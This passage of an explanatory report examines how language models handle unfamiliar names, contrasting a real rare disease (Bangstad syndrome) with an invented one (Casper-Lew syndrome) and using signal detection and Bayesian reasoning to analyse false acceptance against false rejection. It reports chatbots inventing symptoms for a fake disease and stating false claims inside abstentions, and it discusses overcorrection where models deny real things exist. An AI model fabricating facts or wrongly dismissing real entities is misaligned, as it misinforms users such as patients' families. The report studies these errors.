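# Telling Rare Real Things from Invented Ones: How Language Models Judge Unfamiliar Names and Facts

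## Two opposite mistakes about unfamiliar names

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions. People ask them about diseases, chemical compounds, historical figures and court cases, including obscure ones. A chatbot asked about an unfamiliar name can describe an invented thing as if it were real, or dismiss a rare but real thing as invented.

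Take three questions in the same wording.

- What are the main signs of Down syndrome?
- What are the main signs of Bangstad syndrome?
- What are the main signs of Casper-Lew syndrome?

Language models have no difficulty recognizing Down syndrome as real, because the literature on it is enormous. Orphanet, the European reference database on rare diseases, puts it at the top of its list *Prevalence and incidence of rare diseases* (2019), at 95 per 100,000 births.

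Bangstad syndrome is real but very rare. In 1989 Bangstad and colleagues described a Norwegian man of 26 and his sister of 16, who had extreme short stature, worsening loss of coordination, goitre, underactive sex glands and insulin-resistant diabetes. Helmholtz Munich's *Bangstad syndrome* gives the number of known cases as two. Global Genes' *Bangstad syndrome*, which reproduces Orphanet's text from the data of February 2026, adds that nobody has published a further description since 1989. The US National Institutes of Health's Genetic and Rare Diseases Information Center (GARD) still lists the disease under a longer name, in *Bird-headed dwarfism with progressive ataxia, insulin-resistant diabetes, goiter, and primary gonadal insufficiency*.

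Casper-Lew syndrome does not exist. It comes from an experiment in which Omar, Sorin and colleagues put fabricated details in medical questions to test how chatbots would respond (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, 2025). According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025), one chatbot described the syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

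Somebody who had never seen either name would have little basis for judging which is real, because both follow the medical habit of putting one or two surnames before "syndrome". The descriptions don't help either, and may even mislead. Fever with a stiff neck and a headache is a familiar cluster of symptoms, while dwarfism with goitre, ataxia and diabetes sounds made up for a test.

Some evidence suggests that this holds beyond one pair of names. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Two fluent English speakers then rated the plausibility of a selection mixed with rare real names. For technical terms, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between real and invented names. They rated invented events and works about as plausible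 as real ones, though vaguer. A test with two raters can't prove that there is no difference, but if people could recognize invented names by form alone, even a small test should have detected it.

### What a model learns from text

In the main stage of training, a program has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words, and the model learns facts as a by-product. For example, so many passages connect Down syndrome with an extra copy of chromosome 21 that the model becomes very likely to predict that connection.

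This process never supplies a list of the things that exist. *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing*, a 2026 review, makes the general point that training rewards likely sequences of words, not true ones. The training text contained no facts about Casper-Lew syndrome, but it contained thousands of sentences that start with the name of an unfamiliar syndrome, continue with "is a rare", and end with a branch of medicine and some symptoms. The chatbot's description follows exactly that pattern. The text may have contained a few database entries on Bangstad syndrome, but these add less information than their number suggests, because GARD and Global Genes carry nearly identical paragraphs.

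Developers also have to stop collecting text at some date, called the model's training cutoff. The training text doesn't cover anything people discover, establish or name after that date, however famous it has since become.

Most of what is missing or nearly missing, though, is simply obscure. The long tail is the very large number of things that each appear rarely in text. Rare diseases show a similar pattern in numbers of patients. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, counted 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet. They had usable figures for 3,585, and 84.5% of those affect fewer than one person in a million. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, applied mostly worldwide figures to the South African population and found a similar imbalance, with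 404 diseases accounting for 98% of the patients and 3,135 others together accounting for fewer than 1%. For 2,947 of the 3,728 diseases in their study, Orphanet had only counts of published cases or families, not prevalence studies.

Bangstad syndrome is an extreme case, but it belongs to the larger group. Most doctors will never see a patient with a typical disease from the catalogue of rare diseases. The number of patients is an imperfect guide to how much has been written about a disease. A disease with two patients can attract a long literature if its biology is interesting, and a fairly common one can go unstudied.

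Models seem to treat rare real names and invented ones in much the same way. Jung and Gonen tested eight models on four types of question and two sets of names, measuring how often the models abstained, or declined to give the requested fact. They compared invented names with rare real ones (at most 15 appearances in a corpus of 2.3 trillion word pieces) and common ones (at least 500). Where abstention was frequent on invented names, it was usually frequent on rare real ones too, with a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between invented and common names was only 0.322. The abstention rates for invented and rare names were not necessarily equal, but the correlations suggest that obscurity makes a model abstain at least as much as non-existence does.

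### The two errors

Whether the named thing is real, and whether the reply treats it as real, together give four outcomes.

| | The reply treats it as real | The reply treats it as invented |
|---|---|---|
| **Real** (Bangstad syndrome) | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Invented** (Casper-Lew syndrome) | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Testers usually look for false acceptance, since they can make up as many names as they like and be fairly sure that none are real. To measure false rejection, they need obscure real things, and somebody has to check that each one exists.

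Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A developer could eliminate false acceptance by training a model to reject every name it does not recognise, but the model would then reject the real Bangstad syndrome along with the invented Casper-Lew. A change that reduces false acceptance by increasing false rejection is an overcorrection. It will look like an improvement on any test that uses only invented names.

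Correct acceptance means only that the model treats a real thing as real. A reply that called Bangstad syndrome a heart condition would correctly accept a real disease but misinform the person who asked. That ordinary factual error needs to be counted separately.

### Four possible replies

The table does not include "I don't know", which is often a model's best reply. In practice, a model can choose from four replies.

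| Reply | Bangstad syndrome | Casper-Lew syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Describing it | Right, if the details are right | False acceptance |
| Non-recognition: "I do not know this name" | True, if the model has no usable information | True |
| Denial: "There is no such disease" | False rejection | Right |
| Looking it up | Finds the Orphanet and GARD entries | Finds no medical entry, and by now finds news of the experiment |

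A model that says "I do not know this name" is describing its own knowledge. The statement can be true whether or not the disease exists, so it suits both Bangstad and Casper-Lew. Saying "There is no such disease" makes a claim about the world, and a model needs some reason for it beyond not recognizing the name. So many real things are obscure that non-recognition is weak evidence of invention.

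A model that says only that it does not recognize a name gives the user no help in deciding whether the name is real or invented. A parent asking about a name in a geneticist's letter learns only to ask elsewhere. When the model has good grounds for thinking a name is invented, saying so is more useful. A model that answered "I do not know" to every question would never be wrong, but it would not be useful either.

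Some wordings fall between non-recognition and denial. "I am not aware of a recognised condition called Bangstad syndrome" is literally non-recognition, but many readers will take it to mean that the condition is not recognised. "There is no record of it in the medical literature" is a denial, because it makes a claim about the whole literature, and here that claim is false. "I searched Orphanet and found nothing" is fine if the model did the search.

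Research often counts "I don't know" and "that doesn't exist" as the same reply. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted refusals by searching replies for keywords of abstention, apology or denial. This is harmless for invented things, because both replies are acceptable. But the test also had a control group of questions about real things, where the same method counts "I don't know" together with a false claim that the thing does not exist.

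Abstention also covers a range of replies, which Jung and Gonen sorted into five kinds. Some expressed uncertainty, some asked for context, some treated the name as a typing error and suggested another, and some broke the name into parts and guessed. The fifth kind withheld the requested fact but presumed that the thing exists. Suppose a user asks where doctors discovered Casper-Lew syndrome and the model replies that the syndrome has no single place of discovery. Jung and Gonen count this reply as an abstention, and so as a success, but it is a false acceptance by the definitions above because the user still believes the disease exists.

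A model can decline to answer a question and still make false claims in the rest of its reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 also contained specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23, 11 included something false or made up.

Many chatbots can now search the web for a name instead of relying on memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps with invented names, because an empty result prompts the model to abstain. But they expect search to work less well for rare terms that return only a few pages, and for languages other than English, where a search for a real thing may find nothing.

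### Invented things, false claims and new things

A question can assume something untrue, called a false premise, even when every name in it is real. "Which chromosome is missing in Down syndrome?" is about a real condition, so an answer only needs to correct the claim about it: the cause is extra chromosomal material. The question about Casper-Lew syndrome also has a false premise, but an answer to it needs to say that the syndrome itself doesn't exist.

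Liu and colleagues built their test around this difference, although they use "false premise" only for a relation that does not hold between known things. One set had 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines and the like. Another, from other researchers' earlier work, had 4,730 questions, half of which contained false relations between real things. For another set, they took questions people had typed into a search engine and replaced one noun with an invented word.

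A question about an obscure real entity can also contain a false premise. "Why does Bangstad syndrome affect only men?" is an example, because one of the two known patients was a woman. A model can correct the claim only if it has retained that detail. If it hasn't, the accurate reply is again that it doesn't recognize the name, and denying that the disease exists would be a larger mistake than the user's.

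A model can also wrongly reject things newer than its training cutoff. A disease that geneticists named last month looks the same to the model as one a tester made up. New facts about familiar things cause the same problem. A question about a new president's first speech assumes an election result that may not be in the model's training text. The premise is true, so a reply that "corrects" it is a false rejection. The model could accurately say that it doesn't recognize the result and mention its cutoff, and a search would usually settle the matter.

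Testers face the same difficulty. Jung and Gonen labelled a name non-existent if it had no exact match in their corpus, which ends in 2023. They acknowledge that this may have mislabelled some real things, either because the corpus missed them or because people coined the names later. Someone in Melbourne could still found a Screams Short Film Festival, for example. "Levamisole dermatitis" is already a difficult case, because levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and a doctor might read the phrase as an unusual name for something that does happen.

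### Hard cases

An invented entity, in this report, is a name that a tester, a user or a model made up and that refers to nothing. Sherlock Holmes never lived, but he doesn't fit this definition because his name refers to a character in published stories, and one can be right or wrong about him. "Holmes did not exist" is true only if it means a man rather than the character, so a reply has to make clear which it means. By the same reasoning, a minor character in a forgotten novel is an obscure real entity, as hard to tell from a fabrication as Bangstad syndrome is. Publicity can also give a made-up name something to refer to. Casper-Lew syndrome is now a documented fake, as is bixonimania, the made-up skin condition in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, and a model can correctly describe both as fakes.

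Discredited diagnoses need similar care. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed "drapetomania" as a mental illness that made enslaved people run away. A question about how to treat it has a false premise because the illness never existed, but a reply that nobody ever used the term would be a false rejection. Other diagnoses lose their official standing for more routine reasons and may still appear in patients' records. BNDMR (2022), the French national rare disease database, has a separate list for patients whose diagnosis carries an obsolete Orphanet code.

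A misspelt name is harder to classify, since "Bangsted syndrome" as spelt refers to nothing. It seems better to go by what the user meant, which makes a flat denial a false rejection. But a model can apply this rule too generously. "Clutterine", one of Jung and Gonen's invented terms, could pass for a misspelt medicine, and a model that silently replaced it with the nearest real one would be giving advice about a drug the user never mentioned. A guess at the spelling is safe only if the reply presents it as a guess.

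Medicine regularly replaces disease names, but the old names are still real. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues point out that genetic research first increases the number of rare diseases and later reduces it, as several conditions turn out to share one genetic cause. Doctors once took Faisalabad histiocytosis and H syndrome for distinct disorders, and GARD now places both on one spectrum. If somebody has the older name in their records, a good reply accepts it and gives the current one. Bangstad syndrome is a milder case, because GARD files it under the long descriptive name and lists the short one as a synonym. A model could have learned a fair amount about the disease under the long name and still fail to recognise the short one, so "I do not know this name" is a safer reply than "I do not know this disease".

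## Why not recognising a name is weak evidence that it is invented

A model that does not recognise a disease's name and concludes that the disease does not exist is relying on an unstated argument. For Bangstad syndrome, the argument goes like this.

1. I do not recognise the name "Bangstad syndrome".
2. If Bangstad syndrome were real, I would recognise its name.
3. So Bangstad syndrome is not real.

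The argument's conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the first may well be. The second is weaker, because so little has been written about the disease that a model can easily finish training without retaining anything usable about it.

For famous things, the second premise is nearly certain. Suppose a user asks what President Bangstad did about unemployment in the 1930s. Lists of US presidents are so common in training text that a model would almost certainly recognise any real president of that decade. It therefore has good grounds to answer "There was no President Bangstad", even though the same three steps fail for the syndrome.

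People also reason this way. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a "lack-of-knowledge inference", in which someone treats having no information about a claim as evidence that it is false. In their first experiment, lack of knowledge about a claim led people to rate it as less likely to be true. The inference was more certain when the claim was important and when the person lacking the knowledge was an expert. Both conditions make the second premise more plausible, since important facts reach more people and experts hear more of them.

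The expertise has to match the subject, though. If a geneticist who has studied inherited dwarfism for thirty years has never heard of a dwarfism syndrome, that is some reason to doubt it, whereas a family doctor not having heard of it is hardly a reason at all. It is easy to credit a language model with the geneticist's expertise because it can answer hard questions about hundreds of better-known conditions. But it may know less about a disease with two patients than the family doctor could find in a minute.

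### Closed worlds and open worlds

Computer scientists distinguish two ways of treating a missing record. Under a closed-world assumption, a program treats anything missing from its records as false. This works for an airline's timetable. If it shows no Tuesday flight to Oslo, there is none, because the airline decides which flights exist and enters them all. Under an open-world assumption, a missing record leaves the question undecided. For example, a book missing from a town library's catalogue may still exist.

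A model can reasonably treat some subjects as closed and others as open. US presidents and named chemical elements form short, complete lists that a model has almost certainly learned, at least up to its training cutoff. Diseases, compounds, villages, court cases and minor novelists have no such list. Even Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, is incomplete, because it can list a disease only after somebody has described it and an editor has added it.

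Many methods for making models abstain compute one confidence score and reject everything below a cut-off, which amounts to an undeclared closed-world rule. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) objects that this treats low support as rejection. In his tests on five fairly small models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but it barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions that had no answer. A low score could mean that the model was about to get a real fact wrong or that no such fact existed.

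### Sensitivity and threshold

The second premise is a matter of degree. A model will recognise some real things of a given kind and will also find some invented names familiar. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, gives a way to measure both rates.

The theory assumes that each name produces some familiarity in whoever judges it. Familiarity varies around a low average for obscure real names and a somewhat lower one for invented names, so the two groups overlap. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" may well seem more familiar than "Bangstad syndrome", because Melbourne and short film festivals are common subjects. The judge accepts as real every name whose familiarity exceeds a threshold.

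The hit rate is the share of real names that the judge accepts, and the remaining real names are false rejections. The false-alarm rate is the share of invented names that the judge accepts, in other words the rate of false acceptance. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and for the threshold, written c:

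d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. d′ is the distance between the average familiarity of real names and that of invented ones, also measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the judge cannot tell the two kinds of name apart. A positive c means a strict threshold, set above the midpoint between the two averages.

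An illustrative judge finds 60% of rare real names and 90% of invented names unfamiliar, and accepts only the familiar ones. The hit rate is therefore 40% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 and c = 0.77. The middle column below shows how the errors change if the judge moves the threshold and d′ stays the same. The last column shows the errors for a judge with a d′ of 2.

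| Invented names accepted | Real names rejected, d′ = 1.03 | Real names rejected, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 10% | 60% | 24% |
| 30% | 31% | 7% |
| 60% | 10% | 1% |

With a d′ of 1.03, the judge can cut the share of invented names it accepts from 10% to 1% only by raising the share of real names it rejects from 60% to 90%. Changing the threshold can't reduce both error rates, but higher sensitivity can. With a d′ of 2, a judge that accepted 10% of invented names would reject 24% of real ones instead of 60%.

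Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds as the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen real name seems more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one. It is 0.5 for a judge who is guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, converts between d′ and the area with d′ = √2 × z(area). By that formula, a d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an area of about 0.77.

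Both measures depend on the test as well as on the judge. A tester who uses Down syndrome and asthma as the real items will find a high d′, because those names are far from the overlap. That result is weak evidence of how well the judge can tell rare diseases from invented ones.

The formula for d′ also assumes that familiarity has the same spread in both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in every model. The spreads for names are probably unequal too, because real names range from the nearly famous to the nearly unrecorded. If so, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates will shift somewhat with the threshold, and the area under the curve is the safer measure.

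There is good evidence that sensitivity and threshold are separate properties of language models, although it comes from a different task. Dong and colleagues tested whether models know when to call an outside tool, and found two with almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on questions that need a tool and on questions that don't), 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called a tool, even when it should have, while the other called one on most questions, including many that needed none. The two models needed opposite corrections, which their balanced accuracy did not show.

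The researchers also built their own test of 1,880 questions, such as whether to use a humidifier when a room is very dry or when it is dangerously wet. Across 44 models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. Size did not determine the threshold, since two releases of one model, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers could move a model's threshold by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and they could make the shift permanent through training with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy then rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the threshold.

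A prompt can have a similar effect. Wagner writes that telling one model to point out false assumptions "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". The model challenged no premises without the instruction, but with it challenged 74% of the false ones and 57% of the sound ones, a d′ of only about 0.5.

### A test that psychologists built for people

Psychologists faced the same measurement problem in surveys, because some people claim to know things that don't exist. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with fictitious products and similar items. This method detects people's false claims but doesn't measure what they actually know.

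In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) mixed real items with invented ones, called foils. Their Over-Claiming Questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, including physical sciences, historical names and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and three foils made to look plausible. For example, "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid" appear in a list with "photon" and "plate tectonics". People rate each item from 0, "never heard of it", to 6, "know it very well". The researchers then compute d′ as a measure of knowledge and c as a measure of over-claiming at each of the six possible cut-offs on the scale, and average the results.

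They considered counting only claims about foils, but rejected this because that count often rises with the hit rate, so it mixes over-claiming with real knowledge. They also point out that people who over-claim should do so on real items too, so a score based only on foils discards useful information. Anyone who tests a chatbot only on invented names loses the same information.

In the first study, 137 Canadian students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.5, lower than that of the illustrative judge above. Students with higher d′ did better on an IQ test, while those with a lower threshold scored higher on narcissism. In the second study, the researchers warned some of the 239 students that certain items did not exist, and those students over-claimed less. In the third study, 76 students over-claimed more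 when told to make a good impression, even though they had all been warned about the foils and their answers were anonymous.

Later researchers have mostly disputed what a low threshold reveals about a person. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, gave the questionnaire to 704 adults and compared their self-descriptions with ratings by people who knew them and with an ability test. Over-claiming scores were unrelated to how much people exaggerated, but were consistently, and sometimes strongly, related to careless answering. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits or stated and revealed risk preferences*, used invented mathematical concepts and found that over-claiming was linked to confidence but not to narcissism. They also cite a study of more than 1,500 people that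 found a correlation of only 0.12 with narcissism. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017), in *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had*, suggest instead that over-claiming is a by-product of the knowledge that curious people pick up.

These criticisms damage the questionnaire as a test of vanity but do less harm to its design, which still separates knowledge from readiness to say yes. The finding about carelessness is also a warning to anyone who measures thresholds, because c reflects every habit that affects the answers. Dong and colleagues found such a habit in language models. When they reworded their questions so that "No" meant "act", most of the apparent caution in four of 16 models turned out to be a preference for the word "No".

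Paulhus and colleagues note that the foil "cholarine" may attract people who half-remember chlorine, and that some may take it for a typing error. A person who knows no chemistry would not be misled by it. So a little knowledge can make people more likely to accept a foil, at least when it resembles something real.

The surrounding terms also affect whether people claim to know an invented one. According to OBHDP (2025), a management journal's newsletter, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people claimed to know more invented finance terms when these appeared among familiar ones such as "bond" and "annuity" than when they appeared among obscure ones. The familiar terms led people to infer that they knew the subject, and therefore the invented terms too. An earlier paper by the same researchers, summarised in OBHDP (2024), combined 17 studies and found that feeling like an expert encourages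 over-claiming, though real expertise gives modest protection against it.

### How often an unfamiliar name is real

The students' answers also show that not recognising a name is weak evidence that it is invented. On average, a student had never heard of 56% of the 120 real items, about 67, and 75% of the 30 foils, about 22. So about three in four of the items a student had never heard of were real, mainly because the questionnaire contained four times as many real items as foils.

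In ordinary use, the imbalance is probably much greater. The illustrative judge finds 60% of rare real names and 90% of invented names unfamiliar. We assume that, apart from famous names, 98% of the names users ask about are real. The table compares the judge's results on 10,000 such names with those on a test of the same size in which half the names are invented.

| | Ordinary use | Half-invented test |
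|---|---|---|
| Real names | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| Invented names | 200 | 5,000 |
| Real names that seem unfamiliar | 5,880 | 3,000 |
| Invented names that seem unfamiliar | 180 | 4,500 |
| Share of unfamiliar names that are real | 97% | 40% |

This applies Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining new evidence with what one already had reason to believe. An invented name is only one and a half times as likely as a rare real one to seem unfamiliar (90% against 60%). In ordinary use, the odds that a name is real start at 49 to 1, and unfamiliarity lowers them to about 33 to 1. On the test, the odds start even and fall to 2 to 3.

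President Bangstad is different because a model would recognise almost every real president. If it failed to recognise only one famous name in a thousand, an invented name would be 900 times as likely to seem unfamiliar as a real one. Even if the name had a 98% chance of being real beforehand, that chance would drop to about 5% once the model failed to recognise it.

The 98% is an assumption, but with this judge, an unfamiliar name is more likely real than invented whenever more than 60% of the names are real.

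Even a test that includes real names can reward a model for denying too many of them. Suppose a developer tunes a model on the half-invented test, and the model can only accept or deny each name. A model that accepts every name gets 50% of the test right, and one that denies every unfamiliar name gets 65%, so the developer prefers the second. In ordinary use, the first model would judge 98% of names correctly and the second 41%, because the second would deny 5,880 real names to catch 180 invented ones.

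A test in which half the names are invented is still a good way to measure the two error rates, since neither rate depends on the proportion of invented names. But it is a mistake to choose the threshold by overall accuracy on that test. The developer could instead use the two rates to work out how many errors of each kind to expect at the proportion of invented names in users' questions. That proportion is hard to know, because the invented names in a log of users' questions aren't labelled.

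### When to deny, accept or withhold

The best reply also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose, again for illustration, that a false rejection carries a penalty of 10, a false acceptance 5, withholding judgement 1 because the user has to look elsewhere, and a correct reply 0. If p is the probability that the thing is real, each reply has an expected penalty.

| Reply | Cost if real | Cost if invented | Expected cost |
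|---|---|---|---|
| Deny that it exists | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Treat it as real | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − p) |
| Withhold judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denial has a lower expected loss than withholding judgement when 10p is less than 1, which means p is below 0.1. Treating the thing as real has a lower expected loss than withholding judgement when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.8. Between 0.1 and 0.8, the model should withhold judgement.

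If the model could not withhold judgment, it would deny whenever p was below one third. At one third, the two remaining replies have the same expected penalty, about 3.3, so withholding is useful only if its expected penalty is lower.

Under this rule, a model should withhold judgement on the unfamiliar name, rather than deny that it is real, when half the names on the test are invented. The name has a 0.4 probability of being real, so the expected loss is 4 for denial, 3 for acceptance and 1 for withholding. Denial becomes the best reply if nine in ten names on the test are invented, because an unfamiliar name is then real only about 7% of the time.

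In ordinary use, where p is 0.97, the model should treat the name as real under this rule. That doesn't justify describing the disease, because the table leaves out the harm of inventing symptoms for a real one. A suitable reply would be, "I don't recognise this name, but many real diseases are this obscure, so it is worth checking Orphanet."

The developer usually chooses the penalties for errors and for withholding judgement, without writing them down. If training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing carries no penalty and the model will learn to guess. A company that deploys the model may need different penalties. For a pharmacy, the penalty for accepting a non-existent drug might be 50 instead of 5. The model should then treat a name as real only if the probability that it is real is above 0.98, so it would withhold judgement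 on the unfamiliar name at 0.97. Easy access to a search tool lowers the penalty for withholding, which also widens the range of probabilities in which the model should check first. The right penalties also depend on the user, and can differ greatly between a patient and somebody writing a quiz.

Wagner limits error rates directly instead of assigning penalties to errors. In his main test, a model may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of those it would get wrong. Within those limits, it should answer as many as possible of the questions it would get right. A hospital might find it easier to agree on a maximum error rate than on how heavily to penalise an error. But his method covers only the choice between answering and abstaining, so it doesn't help a model decide when a denial is justified.

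Context affects how likely a name is to be real, as well as how much harm a mistake would do. If a parent copies a disease name from a geneticist's letter, the starting probability that it is real might be 99.9%, and the model's failure to recognise it would barely change that. If a user writes that half the names in a list are fake, the starting probability for each name is 50%. For a name that the user got from another chatbot, the starting probability is somewhere in between, since the chatbot may have made it up.

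*Represented but misread* tests this kind of cue by adding a sentence to the prompt that gives the share of AI-written texts in the set as 20, 50 or 80%. If signal detection theory describes the models well, that sentence should change the threshold but not sensitivity.

Context can also mislead a model. Omar and colleagues put their fabricated details inside medical questions, where a model has good reason to think a named disease is probably real. A model that follows the rule will therefore accept some of the fabrications. It could catch more by treating every medical question as a possible trick, but it would then also doubt the parent with the geneticist's letter.

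## How often a thing appears in training text, and what that does to accuracy and confidence

Whether a model recognises a real disease or person depends largely on how much its training text covered that disease or person. Researchers have measured this for several years, first by counting documents and later by using popularity as a substitute. Both measures predict a model's accuracy fairly well, but its confidence much less well.

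### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of several models for the facts behind trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

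The counts were rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Human annotators, who could read the relevant text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare things aren't harder in themselves. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

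Accuracy depended on how often a question's subject and answer appeared in the same document. When they shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. So a name can appear often in training text and the model may still be unable to supply the fact a user wants. For example, a village may appear in thousands of bus timetables that include nothing about its history.

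Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about such facts well from memory. They also doubted that adding more varied text would help much, because what was rare in one large collection was usually rare in the others. Their results don't extend to things missing from the text, because they discarded every question with no matching documents. The most likely explanation for those cases was that the matching software had failed.

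Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models also answer more accurately about more popular things, and Brzezinka (2026) starts from this result in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. Popularity is easier to measure than frequency in training text, because anyone can look up Wikipedia page views, while the training text of many models is secret.

People ask chatbots about obscure things. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, collected 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. All 15 models they tested made more factual errors about the names without a page than about the names with one.

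### What current models recognise

The models in these early studies are now old. More recently, Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, companies and other things. Each question gave a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, with the option to reply "unknown" if the model did not recognise the name. A model got credit only if it stated a correct, specific fact that nobody could have guessed from the question. The table gives the average share of models that did this.

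| Group | Share of models that knew a specific fact |
|---|---|
| Invented people and artefacts | 0.02 or less |
| People listed as authors of GPT-5's system card | 0.09 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad medallists | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |

For the medallists of two other olympiads, the share was 0.03, almost the same as for people who don't exist. If a user asked all 36 models about one of these medallists and none could give any information, the user would learn almost nothing about whether the person was real.

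The score measures knowledge, so "unknown" and an invented biography both get zero. It therefore doesn't show which of the two mistakes a model would make about an obscure name.

The subject of the question explained 56% of the variation in the results, while the choice of model explained only 9%. A user who can't get a useful answer from one current model will therefore often have the same problem with another.

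Importance is a poor guide to which names models recognize. Citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in how well models recognized researchers. Li and Shi think models recognize things that have a distinctive name of their own, which is why a software tool is often better recognized than the person who wrote it. The engineers on a system card's author list helped build one of the best-known products in the world, but their names appear mainly in that list.

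### Polish names

Brzezinka studied popularity within one country. The test set had 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, split into ten equal bands by their Polish Wikipedia page views over twelve months, plus 240 invented ones. The study tested twelve models from four families. It also checked answers from the largest model in each family. Each of these models answered five times about each of 240 real names, and another model marked the answers.

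Bielik-11B, from a family trained on Polish from the start, answered correctly 6% of the time in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular, and its accuracy rose steadily in between. The other three models did much worse. In the most popular band, PLLuM-12B reached 43% and Qwen3-14B only 16%.

On the questions it answered, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy rose from 0% in the lowest popularity band to 25% in the highest. Its overall score looked equally good in every band because the marker counted about 88% of its refusals as correct. The other three models never declined to answer.

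Page views measure what people read about, which is only loosely related to what was in a model's training text. But Bielik's steady rise suggests that, for Polish names, page views are a usable substitute for how often a name appears in that text.

The study also shows the effect of training general-purpose models further on Polish text, which is how developers built the PLLuM models. For each model, Brzezinka computed a familiarity score from its internal activity just before it answered, and correlated the score with page views. A correlation of 0 would mean that the score was unrelated to popularity, and 1 that it ranked the names in the same order as page views. Further training raised the correlation from 0.102 to 0.277 in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.193 to 0.359 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

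Without Polish text, increasing model size had no comparable effect. The correlation was 0.076 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.111 in the largest, which has eight times as many parameters. Asking Gemma the question in English did not help either, which suggests that it was missing information about the names rather than skill in the language.

This matters for any language that is scarce in training text. A writer whom most Polish readers know may appear only rarely in the training text of a model that learned mainly from other languages. The model's failure to recognise a name is then poor evidence that the writer is invented, even if the writer is supposed to be famous. Developers can help by adding text in the language, and this evidence suggests that doing so helps more than making the model bigger. The evidence is limited because models in one family share much of their training, so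 the twelve models are closer to four independent cases.

A familiarity score that ranks names better also doesn't guarantee good answers. PLLuM-12B answered correctly most of the time for only 25 of the 240 real names, and it never declined to answer. Training on additional Polish text seems to have taught it something about which names are well known, but not to be careful about the others.

### Facts that appear once

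Better text and larger models would presumably raise all these figures. But Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue on theoretical grounds that some errors would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern.

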